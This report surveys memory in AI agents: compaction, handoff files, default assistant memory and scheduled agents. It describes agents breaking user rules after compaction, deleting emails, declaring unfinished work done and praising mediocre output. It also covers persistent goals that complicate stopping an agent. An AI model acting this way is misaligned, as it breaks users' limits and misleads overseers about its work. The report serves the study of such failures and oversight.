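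Chen compared company policies, such as a ban on emailing people outside the firm, with general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the policies but only 6 for the norms, which the models often follow without being told. Compaction thus removes rules that an employer or user has added, but leaves the caution that the developer trained into the model's weights.

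The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1's summaries preserved the rules well, and agents working from them broke the rules in 7–13% of trials. When GLM-5.1 worked from a summary by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rules in 53% of trials. A company that uses a cheaper model to write the summaries may therefore change how safely its main model behaves.

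Chen's figures come from deliberately short summaries. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived, but only 23% did with a 15-word limit. Coding agents usually have more room, but they also compact more than once. In a separate test by Chen, violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

Resetting oracles was proposed so that forgetting would interrupt their long-term plans. Compaction discards information much more selectively, so that a model can continue a plan, but the limits on that plan are among the first details lost.

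### Keeping rules out of the summary

Salle and colleagues prompted the model to include constraints that should persist, but its summaries still omitted many of them. Users can improve the odds a little. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate from 24% to 38% for one summariser. Repeating a constraint also helped, up to about 30 repetitions. Compacting earlier works too, with around 90% of constraints surviving in some histories of 10,000 tokens, but a task then needs more compactions, and each one risks losing constraints.

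A better remedy, which Chen calls pinning, is to keep the rules out of the summarised text. The scaffold stores each rule separately and adds it word for word to every new context. In the main tests, this brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was in the ordinary context. Putting the rule in the standing instructions works equally well if the scaffold preserves them, but users often state their rules in the conversation instead.

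Those rules have to be identified first, so Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any constraint it found to a list. The scaffold then attached the list to the summary. This preserved between 90% and 95% of constraints. In questions with two possible answers, one of which broke the constraint, the share of correct choices rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

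MemGPT's working context had already provided a place for rules outside the summary, but the model had to decide to put them there and could later overwrite them. A list that the scaffold maintains doesn't depend on the agent's judgement in the same way, but it needs a method for removing rules. If Yue had approved the agent's suggestions, a pinned instruction to wait would have been out of date. Chen also notes that pinning only works for rules that someone can quote. A preference that a user has shown only by correcting the agent several times may never get onto the list.

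A rule that survives summarization is still only text in the model's input, and the agent in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted emails just after reading the rule. For actions that are hard to undo, the scaffold can enforce the rule even if every summary omits it, for example by refusing every delete command until the user has pressed a button.

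## Handoff notes: coding agents that work across many sessions

Compaction keeps a session going by shortening its context. Developers can also end the session and start a new one with an empty context. The model then learns about the project by reading its files, including a handoff note written for it in an earlier session. Coding agents have worked this way for days or weeks at a time, which makes them the clearest case of pursuing a long-term goal across such sessions.

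### Engineers who forget the last shift

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Its example is a request to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction and no further guidance, did not finish it.

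The agent failed in two ways. First, it tended to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent found unexplained, half-written code, guessed at its purpose and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Second, later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that many features already worked and declare the job done.

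Anthropic's remedy was to give the first session a different prompt from all the others. It calls the first an "initializer agent" and the later ones "coding agents", although they are the same model with the same tools. The first session prepares four things:

- a feature list, which turns the user's request into separate, testable statements (more than 200 for the copy of claude.ai, such as that a user can open a new chat, type a question and get an answer);
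- a progress file, in which every session records what it did;
- a version history in git, a program that saves snapshots of a project's files, each with a short message, and can restore any of them;
- a script that starts the app.

The feature list is meant to keep the agent from declaring the project finished too early. Every feature starts marked as failing, and in later sessions the agent may change only that mark. The prompt tells it in strong terms not to delete or rewrite the tests. Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text. But JSON doesn't prevent such edits, so unless the scaffold rejects forbidden changes, the list stays intact only if the model follows the prompt.

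### The start of a session

Each later session begins with a fixed routine:

1. It checks which folder it is in, since it may edit only the files there.
2. It reads the progress file and the latest messages in the version history.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that still fails.
4. It starts the app with the script and tries the basics, such as sending a message and getting a reply.

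The script means the session doesn't have to work out how to run the app. The quick trial shows whether the previous session left anything broken, so the new session can fix it before adding more. The session then works on its one feature, saves a snapshot and updates the progress file. If a change turns out badly, the session can go back to an earlier snapshot.

Claude also marked features as finished without testing them properly. It ran small tests on the code but didn't notice when a feature failed for someone using the website. Results improved greatly once Claude had a tool for clicking through the site in a browser, as a person would. It still couldn't see one type of pop-up window, and features that relied on those windows tended to have more bugs.

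These files record most of what an agent needs to pursue a long goal. The feature list holds the aim and the remaining steps, and the progress file and version history show what has been done. Anthropic gives no success rates with and without each file, so its account is better evidence of how agents fail than of how well each remedy works. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of the basic method in an evening with a short script and a JSON file.

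### Rules for every session

A progress file belongs to one job. Rules that apply to every job in a project go into an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. The scaffold adds this file to the context at the start of each session. Teaching slides from UT Austin suggest putting a map of the project, its commands, conventions and safety rules in the main file, with further files for individual folders. They also advise developers to add any correction they keep repeating and to delete obsolete notes, because an outdated instruction misleads the agent in every later session.

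A rule in such a file doesn't have to be preserved through repeated summaries, but it does have to be loaded into the model's context. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested nine rules, with four runs for each. Claude Code followed them in 32 of the 36 runs when the file was named CLAUDE.md, but in only 14 when it was renamed AGENTS.md, which Claude Code doesn't load by default. One rule, which depended on the file's statement of what should take priority, failed in every run with every scaffold.

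The same researchers measured the harm that outdated reference material can do. On tasks using the Torch programming library, agents passed 71.1% without documentation, 75.6% with documentation for the right version, and only 37.8% with documentation for other versions. An agent starting a new session has no memory of earlier sessions that would give it reason to doubt an old file.

### Starting afresh or summarising

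Ending a session on purpose can help even when compaction would have kept it going. In a later post on its scaffolds, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work too early when it seemed to be nearing the end of its context window. The developers called this "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix it, but a reset with a handoff note did, because the next session had an empty window. But the note had to contain everything the next session needed, and each handover used extra tokens and took extra time.

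Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this habit, so the developers dropped the resets and ran each build as one long session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that a scaffold contains assumptions about what a model can't do, which go out of date as models improve. Some handoffs were therefore a workaround for one model's weakness. Others are harder to avoid, for example when several agents work at once and none has the whole project in its context.

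### Two thousand sessions and a C compiler

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a much larger project of this kind in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The agents had to write a compiler for the language C from scratch. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and this one had to be good enough to compile the core of the Linux operating system. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access.

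The scaffold was a few lines of script that started a session with a fixed prompt, waited for it to end, and started another in a fresh container, an isolated environment with no trace of the previous session's context. Developers call this a Ralph loop. Claude's instructions were to split the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next, and continue until the result was perfect. Sixteen of these loops ran in parallel, sharing one git repository.

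The agents claimed tasks by creating files. To claim the work on "if" statements, for example, an agent would add a file called parse_if_statement.txt to a folder of current tasks. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git forced the second to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim file. The agents had no manager, no other way to communicate and no procedure for keeping them to the overall goal. Most of them took the "next most obvious" problem. When an agent was stuck on a bug, it often kept a list of the approaches that had failed.

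The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which averages to about $10, a million tokens read and 70,000 written per session. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is about a million tokens, or less than 1% of what the agents wrote. The rest was reasoning, commands, notes and code that agents replaced in later sessions.

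The compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processors, passes 99% of most standard test suites and can compile the video game Doom. Carlini spent most of the effort on tests and the information they gave the agents. The tests printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context, and stored the details in a file. A fast mode ran a 1% or 10% sample, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running tests.

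Linux was the hardest part to divide among the agents. When the tests were hundreds of small programs, each agent could work on a different failure. Linux was one huge program, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. The solution was to compile most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result didn't work, the problem was in the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and the agent could narrow it down. Agents with different selections found different bugs.

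Several things still failed:

- The compiler could not produce compact enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its output came to more than 60 kilobytes, the limit was 32, and it called GCC instead.
- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, still had bugs, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- It compiled many existing programs, but not all.
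- The programs it produced were slower than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. In the passage Willison quotes, Lattner compares it to a competent textbook implementation of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce.

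### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The strongest later example is a mathematical proof written as code. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had written out a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of agents worked on it largely autonomously for about eleven days, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

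The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a human effort to do the same, which he had expected to take ten years. *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, congratulates Anthropic and notes that the agents followed a 1995 account of the proof, while Buzzard's project used a more modern route. The agents' proof is about 13 million lines long and includes some 30,000 smaller theorems.

张 (2026) reports in *AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that early in the work agents forgot what others had finished, repeated it and sometimes stopped cooperating. The researchers, led by Tianyi Peng of Columbia University, then used a tool called Prove2Me to give the agents a live list of finished and open tasks, which also helped them build on one another's results. The compiler project's claim files had shown which agent was working on what, but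 an agent had to look through the repository to learn what was already there.

*Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026), a paper from outside the large laboratories, describes a scaffold that runs existing coding agents through repeated rounds of planning, coding and testing. On three sets of programming tasks, three rounds in the scaffold raised scores by an average of 52% over the same agents on their own. At that rate, a score of 40 would rise to about 61. A longer run of more than 70 rounds over several days produced a playable first-person shooter with a story and sound.

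### Why programs are good to hand over

A program serves as a memory of earlier work, since a new session can read it and run it. The version history adds the order of the changes and the reasons for them. Notes are still necessary for what the program doesn't show, such as an approach that someone tried and abandoned.

Tests are the other advantage, because they keep one session's mistakes from becoming the next session's starting point. Suppose that a project has 200 features and that a session gets its feature right nine times out of ten. Without tests, about 20 broken features end up marked as finished. Now suppose that a test catches nine out of ten failures and sends the feature back. Out of 100 attempts, 90 succeed, nine fail the test and one faulty feature slips through. The share of accepted features that don't work is then

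1 / (90 + 1) ≈ 1.1%,

or about two of the 200. The price is some 20 extra sessions. If the project keeps the tests and runs them after every change, they also catch damage to older features. Carlini added such a rule near the end, when new code had begun to break old code frequently.

The method depends on how much the test covers. Carlini warns that the test has to be nearly perfect, because Claude will otherwise solve the wrong problem, and that people easily see tests pass and assume the job is done. Lean's checker comes close to perfect because it accepts a proof only if every step follows, but people still have to check that the stated theorem is the one they wanted.

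No such test exists for work that people judge by taste. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own designs even when the quality was obviously mediocre. Adding a second agent as a critic helped, mainly because developers found it easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make the designer critical of its own work. The critic also needed several rounds of correction, because early versions found real faults and then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. The developer sometimes preferred a website version from the middle of a run to the last one, so an agent that continues from the latest version can be building on one the developer likes less.

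In another trial, agents built a music program in about four hours for $124. The critic noticed that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, but it couldn't judge the music, because Claude can't hear.

The other weak spot is work that leaves little for the next session to inspect. An agent that negotiates with ten suppliers by phone changes what those suppliers expect, but no file contains the result unless the agent writes it down. If the agent notes that a supplier agreed to a discount, the next session can't run a test to confirm it. Anthropic developed its method for web apps, and wrote in 2025 that some of the lessons would probably carry over to scientific research and financial modelling. The Fermat project extends the evidence to mathematics that a computer can check step by step.

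### One agent or two thousand?

The compiler project had one goal, sixteen loops and nearly 2,000 sessions, none of which remembered another. Whether that amounts to one agent depends on what makes something the same agent over time. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that systems built on language models don't meet the usual conditions:

- identifiability: an observer can tell what belongs to the agent and what doesn't;
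- continuity: it remains the same agent from moment to moment while it runs;
- persistence: it remains the same agent across separate runs;
- consistency: its descriptions and actions don't contradict one another.

Perrier and Bennett argue that such systems remain "ontologically stateless" even with external memory, tools and planning software. Memory only adds text to the model's context and does not change the model itself. Whatever seems to last therefore depends on how someone selects, shortens or rearranges that text. Random sampling and the model's sensitivity to wording can also lead the next answer to contradict the record. Perrier and Bennett write that a single contradictory token can unravel a plan.

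The compiler project is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim about plans. Its sessions sampled their words at random, started with no memory of earlier work and made many mistakes, yet over two weeks they converged on one working program. Contradictions did occur, as when sixteen agents overwrote one another's fixes, but the project held together because the tests exposed bad changes and the prompt gave every session the same goal. A plan that exists only as text in a model's context is as fragile as the paper describes, but this one was also supported by the tests and the shared prompt.

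"Stateless" also seems the wrong word for the whole system, because the scaffold kept plenty of state in the repository. Perrier and Bennett are right that the model is stateless, but they apply the word to the agent, which by their own account includes the scaffold. Zhou and colleagues treat the line between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance. They borrow from the philosophical idea of extended cognition, that a notebook can be part of a person's thinking, without committing to its stronger claims about what minds are. If the repository counts as part of the agent, the agent has a great deal of state.

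The paper's argument about identifiability is stronger. When two systems share a model and have overlapping memories, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. The compiler project fits that description. Carlini counts sixteen agents, one for each loop, but one could equally count each session as an agent, or the whole project as one. The best count depends on its purpose. Counting sessions is useful for tracing a bug, since the version history can help to find the session that introduced it, while someone asking what all the work was for can treat the project as a single agent.

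Perrier and Bennett anticipate the objection that people and companies change as well. They reply that a person persists however others describe them, and that a company persists through reliable legal practices. The company comparison supports the objection, since a repository, a set of tests and a rule for claiming tasks also give a project stable practices that outlast individual workers. But a company's purpose is harder to replace than the agents' aim. One edit to the prompt file would have given all sixteen loops a new aim at their next session. An agent might have noticed that the new aim didn't fit the existing code, but it would have had no memory of the old one.

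The test of instruction files by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that much of what stays constant lies outside the model. When they replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek V4 Flash in the same scaffold, the agent followed the rules in 32 of 36 runs with each model. Renaming a file had made far more difference. In the Fermat project, the agents began to work as a group only after they had a shared task list. Developers could measure how unified such a group is, for instance by the share of work that its agents duplicate or overwrite. Perrier and Bennett similarly call for tests of how far a system remains the same agent over time.

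Sessions can share a goal without being a single agent. For anyone who wants to stop or redirect such a project, where the goal is stored matters more than whether the sessions are one agent. Ending a session achieves little, because the script starts another. In one instance, Claude accidentally ended its own loop with a command that shut down every running script, but the repository remained, so a new loop could continue the work. An operator has to stop the scripts or change the prompt, which works when someone wrote the goal into a file but not when it is a tendency in the model's weights.

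## Assistants that keep memory by default

Developers gave coding agents a memory by writing prompts and files for them. By late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had cross-session memory that users didn't have to set up. The models are still stateless, so the companies' software selects what to keep from a conversation, stores it and adds it to later chats.

### ChatGPT's two kinds of memory

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a user who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the user later asks for help with the child's birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

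This first form of memory, "saved memories", is a list of short facts. ChatGPT usually added one only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Users could read the list and delete entries. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a later account of the feature, ChatGPT still forgot whatever it hadn't written down, and entries went out of date, so the Singapore trip was still listed as upcoming after the user had come home.

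The second form arrived on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on a paying user's past chats as well as the list. Free users got a lighter version in June. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) explains that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of the user's earlier conversations, updated it often and put it into the context at the start of every new chat. Willison, a programmer, could read the summary by asking the model to print everything under its headings, which worked because the text was part of the input. The summary recorded his home in Half Moon Bay, California, his fondness for pelicans and his average message length.

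Willison had noticed the feature after asking ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large "Half Moon Bay" sign that Willison hadn't asked for. Willison also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because earlier chats available to the model showed where Willison lived. Willison could see and correct what the model would read from the saved list, but not what it would read from the summary.

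In 2026, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around a background process it calls dreaming, which reads many conversations and rewrites the stored profile. For example, after a trip, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to say that the user went there. Users can read and correct a summary of the profile, but the summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use. ChatGPT now also looks up relevant material, including files and any emails the user has connected, when that is likely to improve an answer.

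Keeping a profile up to date is difficult, at least for small models. Hu, Shuai and Chien (2026), in *Memory, Know Your Place*, ran a 302-turn history through Mem0, one of the memory systems in the energy comparison above. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the stored facts scored 0.49 out of 1 for agreement with the current facts. The score rose to 1 when ordinary software applied each change by fixed rules. But the researchers had told the software what each change meant, whereas a chat product has to work that out from the user's words.

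### Claude, Gemini and the off switches

Claude's memory began in 2025 as an optional feature for companies. The early version summarised a user's chats and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026), Anthropic extended the chat app's memory to Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks, on 25 August 2026. Claude now saves short files on separate topics during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next chat starts with the new date. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that memory is on by default for individual users, free or paying. In company accounts, it is off by default.

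Google added a similar feature to Gemini in August 2025, along with the temporary chats that 9to5Google (2025) described. Gemini draws "personalised insights" from the chats saved in a user's account and shows some of these insights in a summary the user can edit.

All three products let users switch memory off, but the switches do different things. The table describes them as of late 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

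| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat, which can still read old memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" | Incognito chat | Temporary chat, which Google stores for 72 hours |
| Turning memory off | Old chats remain, and memory can be rebuilt from them later | "Pause" keeps the memories, "reset" deletes them for good | Memory and the saving of chats have separate settings |
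| Deleting an old chat | A saved memory from it may remain | Memories from it remain | Gemini stops using it to personalise answers |
| Sensitive topics | Can enter memory if the user shares them | Off by default, and some are never stored | Gemini may use them |

To remove one fact completely from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete it from the memory summary, the saved memories, the original chat, any uploaded files and any connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up. Under Claude's daily summary, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from memory, but the newer topic files stay until the user deletes them separately.

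Even with memory off, a ChatGPT conversation may not be entirely stateless. OpenAI reserves the right to use some context from outside the conversation for safety in "rare, high-risk situations", including in temporary chats. Some dangers show only across several conversations, which is why a safety check can need history and why LawZero's guardrail might need a log.

### What the companies wanted from memory

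The companies' main argument for memory is that people dislike repeating themselves. OpenAI says future conversations should start from "shared context rather than from scratch". It gives the example of a diver who asks which parts an underwater camera needs for automatic flash. With memory, ChatGPT names a part for the diver's own camera and housing, instead of returning a general shopping list and leaving the diver to check what fits. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* similarly promises that a sales team won't have to explain each client again.

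Memory can also help companies keep users. OpenAI told users in 2025 that ChatGPT becomes more useful the more they use it. That added usefulness makes ChatGPT harder to leave, although import tools have reduced the difficulty.

The limits the companies announced mostly concern privacy. In 2024, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked it to. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects by default, and never stores government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Anthropic acknowledged that memory raised "new safety considerations" and released it in stages, starting with workplaces. These measures protect users from embarrassment, exposure and fraud. They do little about the danger that Ord and Armstrong had in mind when they proposed resets, because an AI could follow a plan for months without storing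 any of this personal information.

Privacy rules are also the main reason some customers still get less memory. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude's memory to organisations with agreements under HIPAA, the American law on health data, and OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in its healthcare product.

### When the provider keeps the conversation

Developers have gone through a similar change. With a stateless interface, they could guarantee a fresh start by sending no earlier text. OpenAI now recommends its stateful Responses interface, although developers can stop it from storing an exchange by setting "store" to false. Its conversation objects can hold commands and their results as well as messages, and a program can resume one from another device or in a later job. According to OpenAI's *Conversations*, deleting a conversation object doesn't delete the messages and other items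 in it.

Anthropic goes further with a service that runs the whole agent. Its *Claude Managed Agents overview* calls the service "stateful by design". The developer chooses a model, instructions and tools, and Anthropic's servers run the agent's loop. They keep the history of events, the agent's files and its outputs, and can start new runs on a schedule. Unless the customer hosts it, the service stores too much to qualify for zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no customer data after answering. Developers who want to build their own loop can still use the older stateless interface.

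A new session on this service still begins with an empty context. To carry something over, the developer attaches a memory store, a collection of text files that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a session can have up to eight stores, each with up to 10,000 files.

The design handles some problems that earlier scaffolds relied on the model to avoid. In Anthropic's method for building web apps, a prompt told the agent not to rewrite the feature list. A memory store can instead be made read-only, so that the file system rejects any attempt to write to it. Every change also creates a new version, which the service keeps for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that a log shows which agent and session a memory came from. If someone notices within that time that an agent saved a false note, the developer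 can find the session responsible and restore the earlier text. This doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of the note, such as sending an email. Several agents can share a store, so the note may have misled others too.

When the provider stores the state, developers have a harder time verifying that a session starts fresh, but the provider has a complete record to inspect. If developers hold the transcripts instead, the provider sees each call but may not know which calls belong together.

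### OpenClaw's files

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that deleted Yue's emails, keeps its memory on the owner's side. It launched in January 2026, runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. OpenClaw's documentation says that the model remembers only what the program saves to disk, and that "there is no hidden state". The memory consists of text files in Markdown, a simple format that people can read and edit in any text editor:

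- USER.md holds the owner's preferences, written as instructions.
- MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions.
- A dated file for each day holds notes on what happened.
- DREAMS.md holds a diary of how the program has reorganised the rest, for the owner to review.

At the start of a session, the scaffold loads the first two files. After a reset, it also loads the notes from today and yesterday. The agent can search older notes by meaning and by keyword. If MEMORY.md grows too long, the file stays intact but the model receives a shortened copy, which may omit lines that the owner can still read in the file.

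The agent writes many of these notes itself. Before compaction, the scaffold gives it a silent turn to save anything important. A background process, also called dreaming, scores the daily notes and moves the ones that keep proving useful into MEMORY.md. It excludes material from untrusted sources, so a sentence on a web page doesn't become a permanent belief. The filter is part of this background process, but the agent can also write notes during a conversation.

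OpenClaw's developers advise owners to include in a note when the assistant may act on it. The note "Send the contract" is risky if the owner meant to send it only after the lawyer had approved it. The developers also warn that memory doesn't enforce policy, and recommend approval settings for firm limits.

### A note and a timer

Most chatbots act only when someone writes to them, but OpenClaw also runs on a schedule. According to OpenClaw's documentation from April 2026, this "heartbeat" ran every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic accounts. The scaffold sent the model a fixed prompt to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a code word that the scaffold removed, so the owner saw nothing. The prompt also included an instruction not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", which suggests that the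 developers had seen the model do this.

Waking up this often can be expensive. If each of the 48 daily wake-ups loads a full history of about 100,000 tokens, the total is about 4.8 million tokens a day. OpenClaw could instead start each wake-up in a fresh session with 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, which would reduce the daily total to between 96,000 and 240,000. This works only because the files contain the information needed for the next wake-up.

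By November 2026, the heartbeat had become one scheduled job among others. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that a new installation creates a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes, which the owner can edit or delete. Each job has its own notes, which the agent can update while the job runs. The notes are stored in a database, so an owner who reads only the Markdown files will miss them. Other projects have copied the idea. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a command that gives the Hermes agent a recurring instruction, such as checking a piece of software every ten minutes.

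Suppose that an airline owes someone a refund and has promised to pay by 14 March. The owner asks an agent to make sure that the money arrives. What happens next depends on whether the agent has a memory, a timer or both:

| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| No timer | The agent answers and the errand is lost when the session ends | The errand is on file, but nothing happens until the owner writes again |
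| Timer | The agent wakes up every half hour and doesn't know about the refund | On 15 March the agent reads the note, checks the account, writes to the airline and notes when to check again |

In the loop (y, m′) = f(x, m), a person used to supply the new input x. With a timer, software supplies x, which can be the same sentence every time. The agent's behaviour still changes between wake-ups because m and the results from its tools have changed. If the refund takes six steps and the owner opens the chat twice a week, an agent that waits for the owner needs about three weeks to finish. An agent with a timer can take each step within half an hour of the airline's reply.

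The same combination can repeat a mistake. If the agent emails the airline but fails to record it, at the next wake-up it will find the refund unpaid and no record of the email, and the airline may get 48 emails in a day. An agent that can read the owner's sent mail has some protection, since the mailbox then serves as memory. For the same reason, a timer without memory files can be enough for a long errand if the agent can tell from the work itself how much has been done.

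A timer also removes a safeguard. A user who pasted transcripts could end an errand by no longer pasting them, but OpenClaw continues it until someone intervenes. To end the errand, the owner has to delete both the scheduled job and its notes. Deleting only the job stops the wake-ups but leaves the errand in the files, where the agent may find it during the next conversation. If only the notes are deleted, the timer keeps running and OpenClaw still runs the check, although it skips a check whose checklist is present but empty.

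### What else persists

Notes are only part of what an agent like this carries forward. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on stored state. Their list of what persists includes:

- task ledgers, which record open jobs and obligations;
- permissions, such as an owner's consent to purchases below a certain price;
- credentials, such as a stored login for the owner's bank;
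- commitments to other people, such as a half-completed purchase;
- triggers, which determine when the agent acts unprompted.

The agent that chases the refund might have all five. If its diary were deleted, the login would still work and the airline would still expect a reply. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored login can keep granting access long after the user meant it to end, and that an old summary can override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher.

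The survey proposes six questions about every stored item. Suppose an agent has stored the note "Purchases under €50 are fine." Who had the authority to approve these purchases? Does the approval cover only groceries or everything? Can the owner withdraw it? Did it come from the owner or from an email that the agent read? If it was wrong, can anyone trace and reverse the purchases? Is the note a fact about the owner's habits or a permission to spend? Testing whether the agent remembers the note accurately doesn't answer any of these questions. The survey finds that researchers have worked far more on storing and retrieving state than on correcting it or giving it up.

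Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a passing remark can become "silently authoritative" once a system has stored it and later retrieves it as established knowledge. They want developers to test whole series of interactions and to be able to suspend writing to memory when something looks wrong. The paper is a perspective article, and they say the research behind it doesn't establish how common such failures are in products.

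Ding and colleagues explain that safety was easier to argue for when agents started clean, because a designer could check just the current prompt and permissions. Once old state can authorise new actions, that check misses part of what causes them. The paper's definition of "always-on" is broad, however. It covers a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks, even if it runs only when someone opens it. That assistant has the problems of stale and false notes, but its user still decides when it acts. For anyone worried about plans that continue without supervision, agents that run on a timer deserve their own category.

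### Learning in the weights

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged. Ding and colleagues also count the model's parameters among the places where an agent's state can be stored, and a company could in principle update them as people use the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead describe the memory in their public assistants of 2026 as stored text that the model reads.

Conversations can still affect a model's weights later, through training. OpenAI may train on a personal user's chats and remembered information if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, and Google trains on saved Gemini chats. This training produces a new model that serves everyone, and its weights stay fixed during later chats, even with the users who supplied the data. The difference between retraining a model and having it learn during use would matter less if retraining happened sooner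 after each chat. People who run open-weight models can already retrain them on their own conversations as often as they like.

State stored in the weights would be much harder to supervise. If Claude's memory file lists the wrong employer for a user, the user can open the file and correct it. In the weights, the same mistake would be spread over a vast number of parameters, with no line to find or delete. An investigator could question the model about what it had learned, but would have to rely on its answers. If all users shared the updated weights, what one person taught the model might also affect its answers to others.

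An operator could still reset the model by loading a saved copy of its earlier weights. That would also discard everything useful the model had learned since the copy was made, whereas OpenClaw's owner can delete a single sentence.

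## Experiments with memory switched on and off

If an assistant that has kept notes for six months leaks a customer's address, it might have done so without the notes. Researchers can check by running the same agent on the same inputs with its external memory disabled. Any difference between this memory-off baseline and the run with memory comes from the memory or from chance.

Comparing agents with memory switched on and off can help show whether they fail at long tasks because they lack memory, and whether memory makes them less safe. Researchers have begun to use these comparisons to study safety. The best-known experiments on long tasks changed the amount of memory or emptied the context, but never removed an agent's memory for a whole run.

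### A small business with a short memory

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine for months. Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, also has AI agents run real vending machines.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders products by email and waits a few days for delivery. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from factors such as price, weekday, season and weather. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

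In each call, the model read only the latest 30,000 tokens of the history. To make up for this, it could save text in a scratchpad, a table of named values or a vector store. A person who played the same game for five hours used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

That person ended with $844 in cash and stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Every model had runs that collapsed, usually because the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email. They came later in the day, so the attempt to stock the machine failed. Instead of waiting or checking again, the agents pursued an imaginary problem and rarely recovered. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent declared the business closed,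 noticed that the $2 fee continued, and tried to report it to the FBI as a cybercrime. For about 1,300 messages in one run, o3-mini wrote about using its tools instead of using them.

### Did the agents forget?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits did not cause these breakdowns. They compared the day on which each model's context reached the 30,000-token limit with the day on which its sales stopped:

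| Model | Average final worth | Context full (day) | Sales stopped (day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 52 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 33 | 35 |
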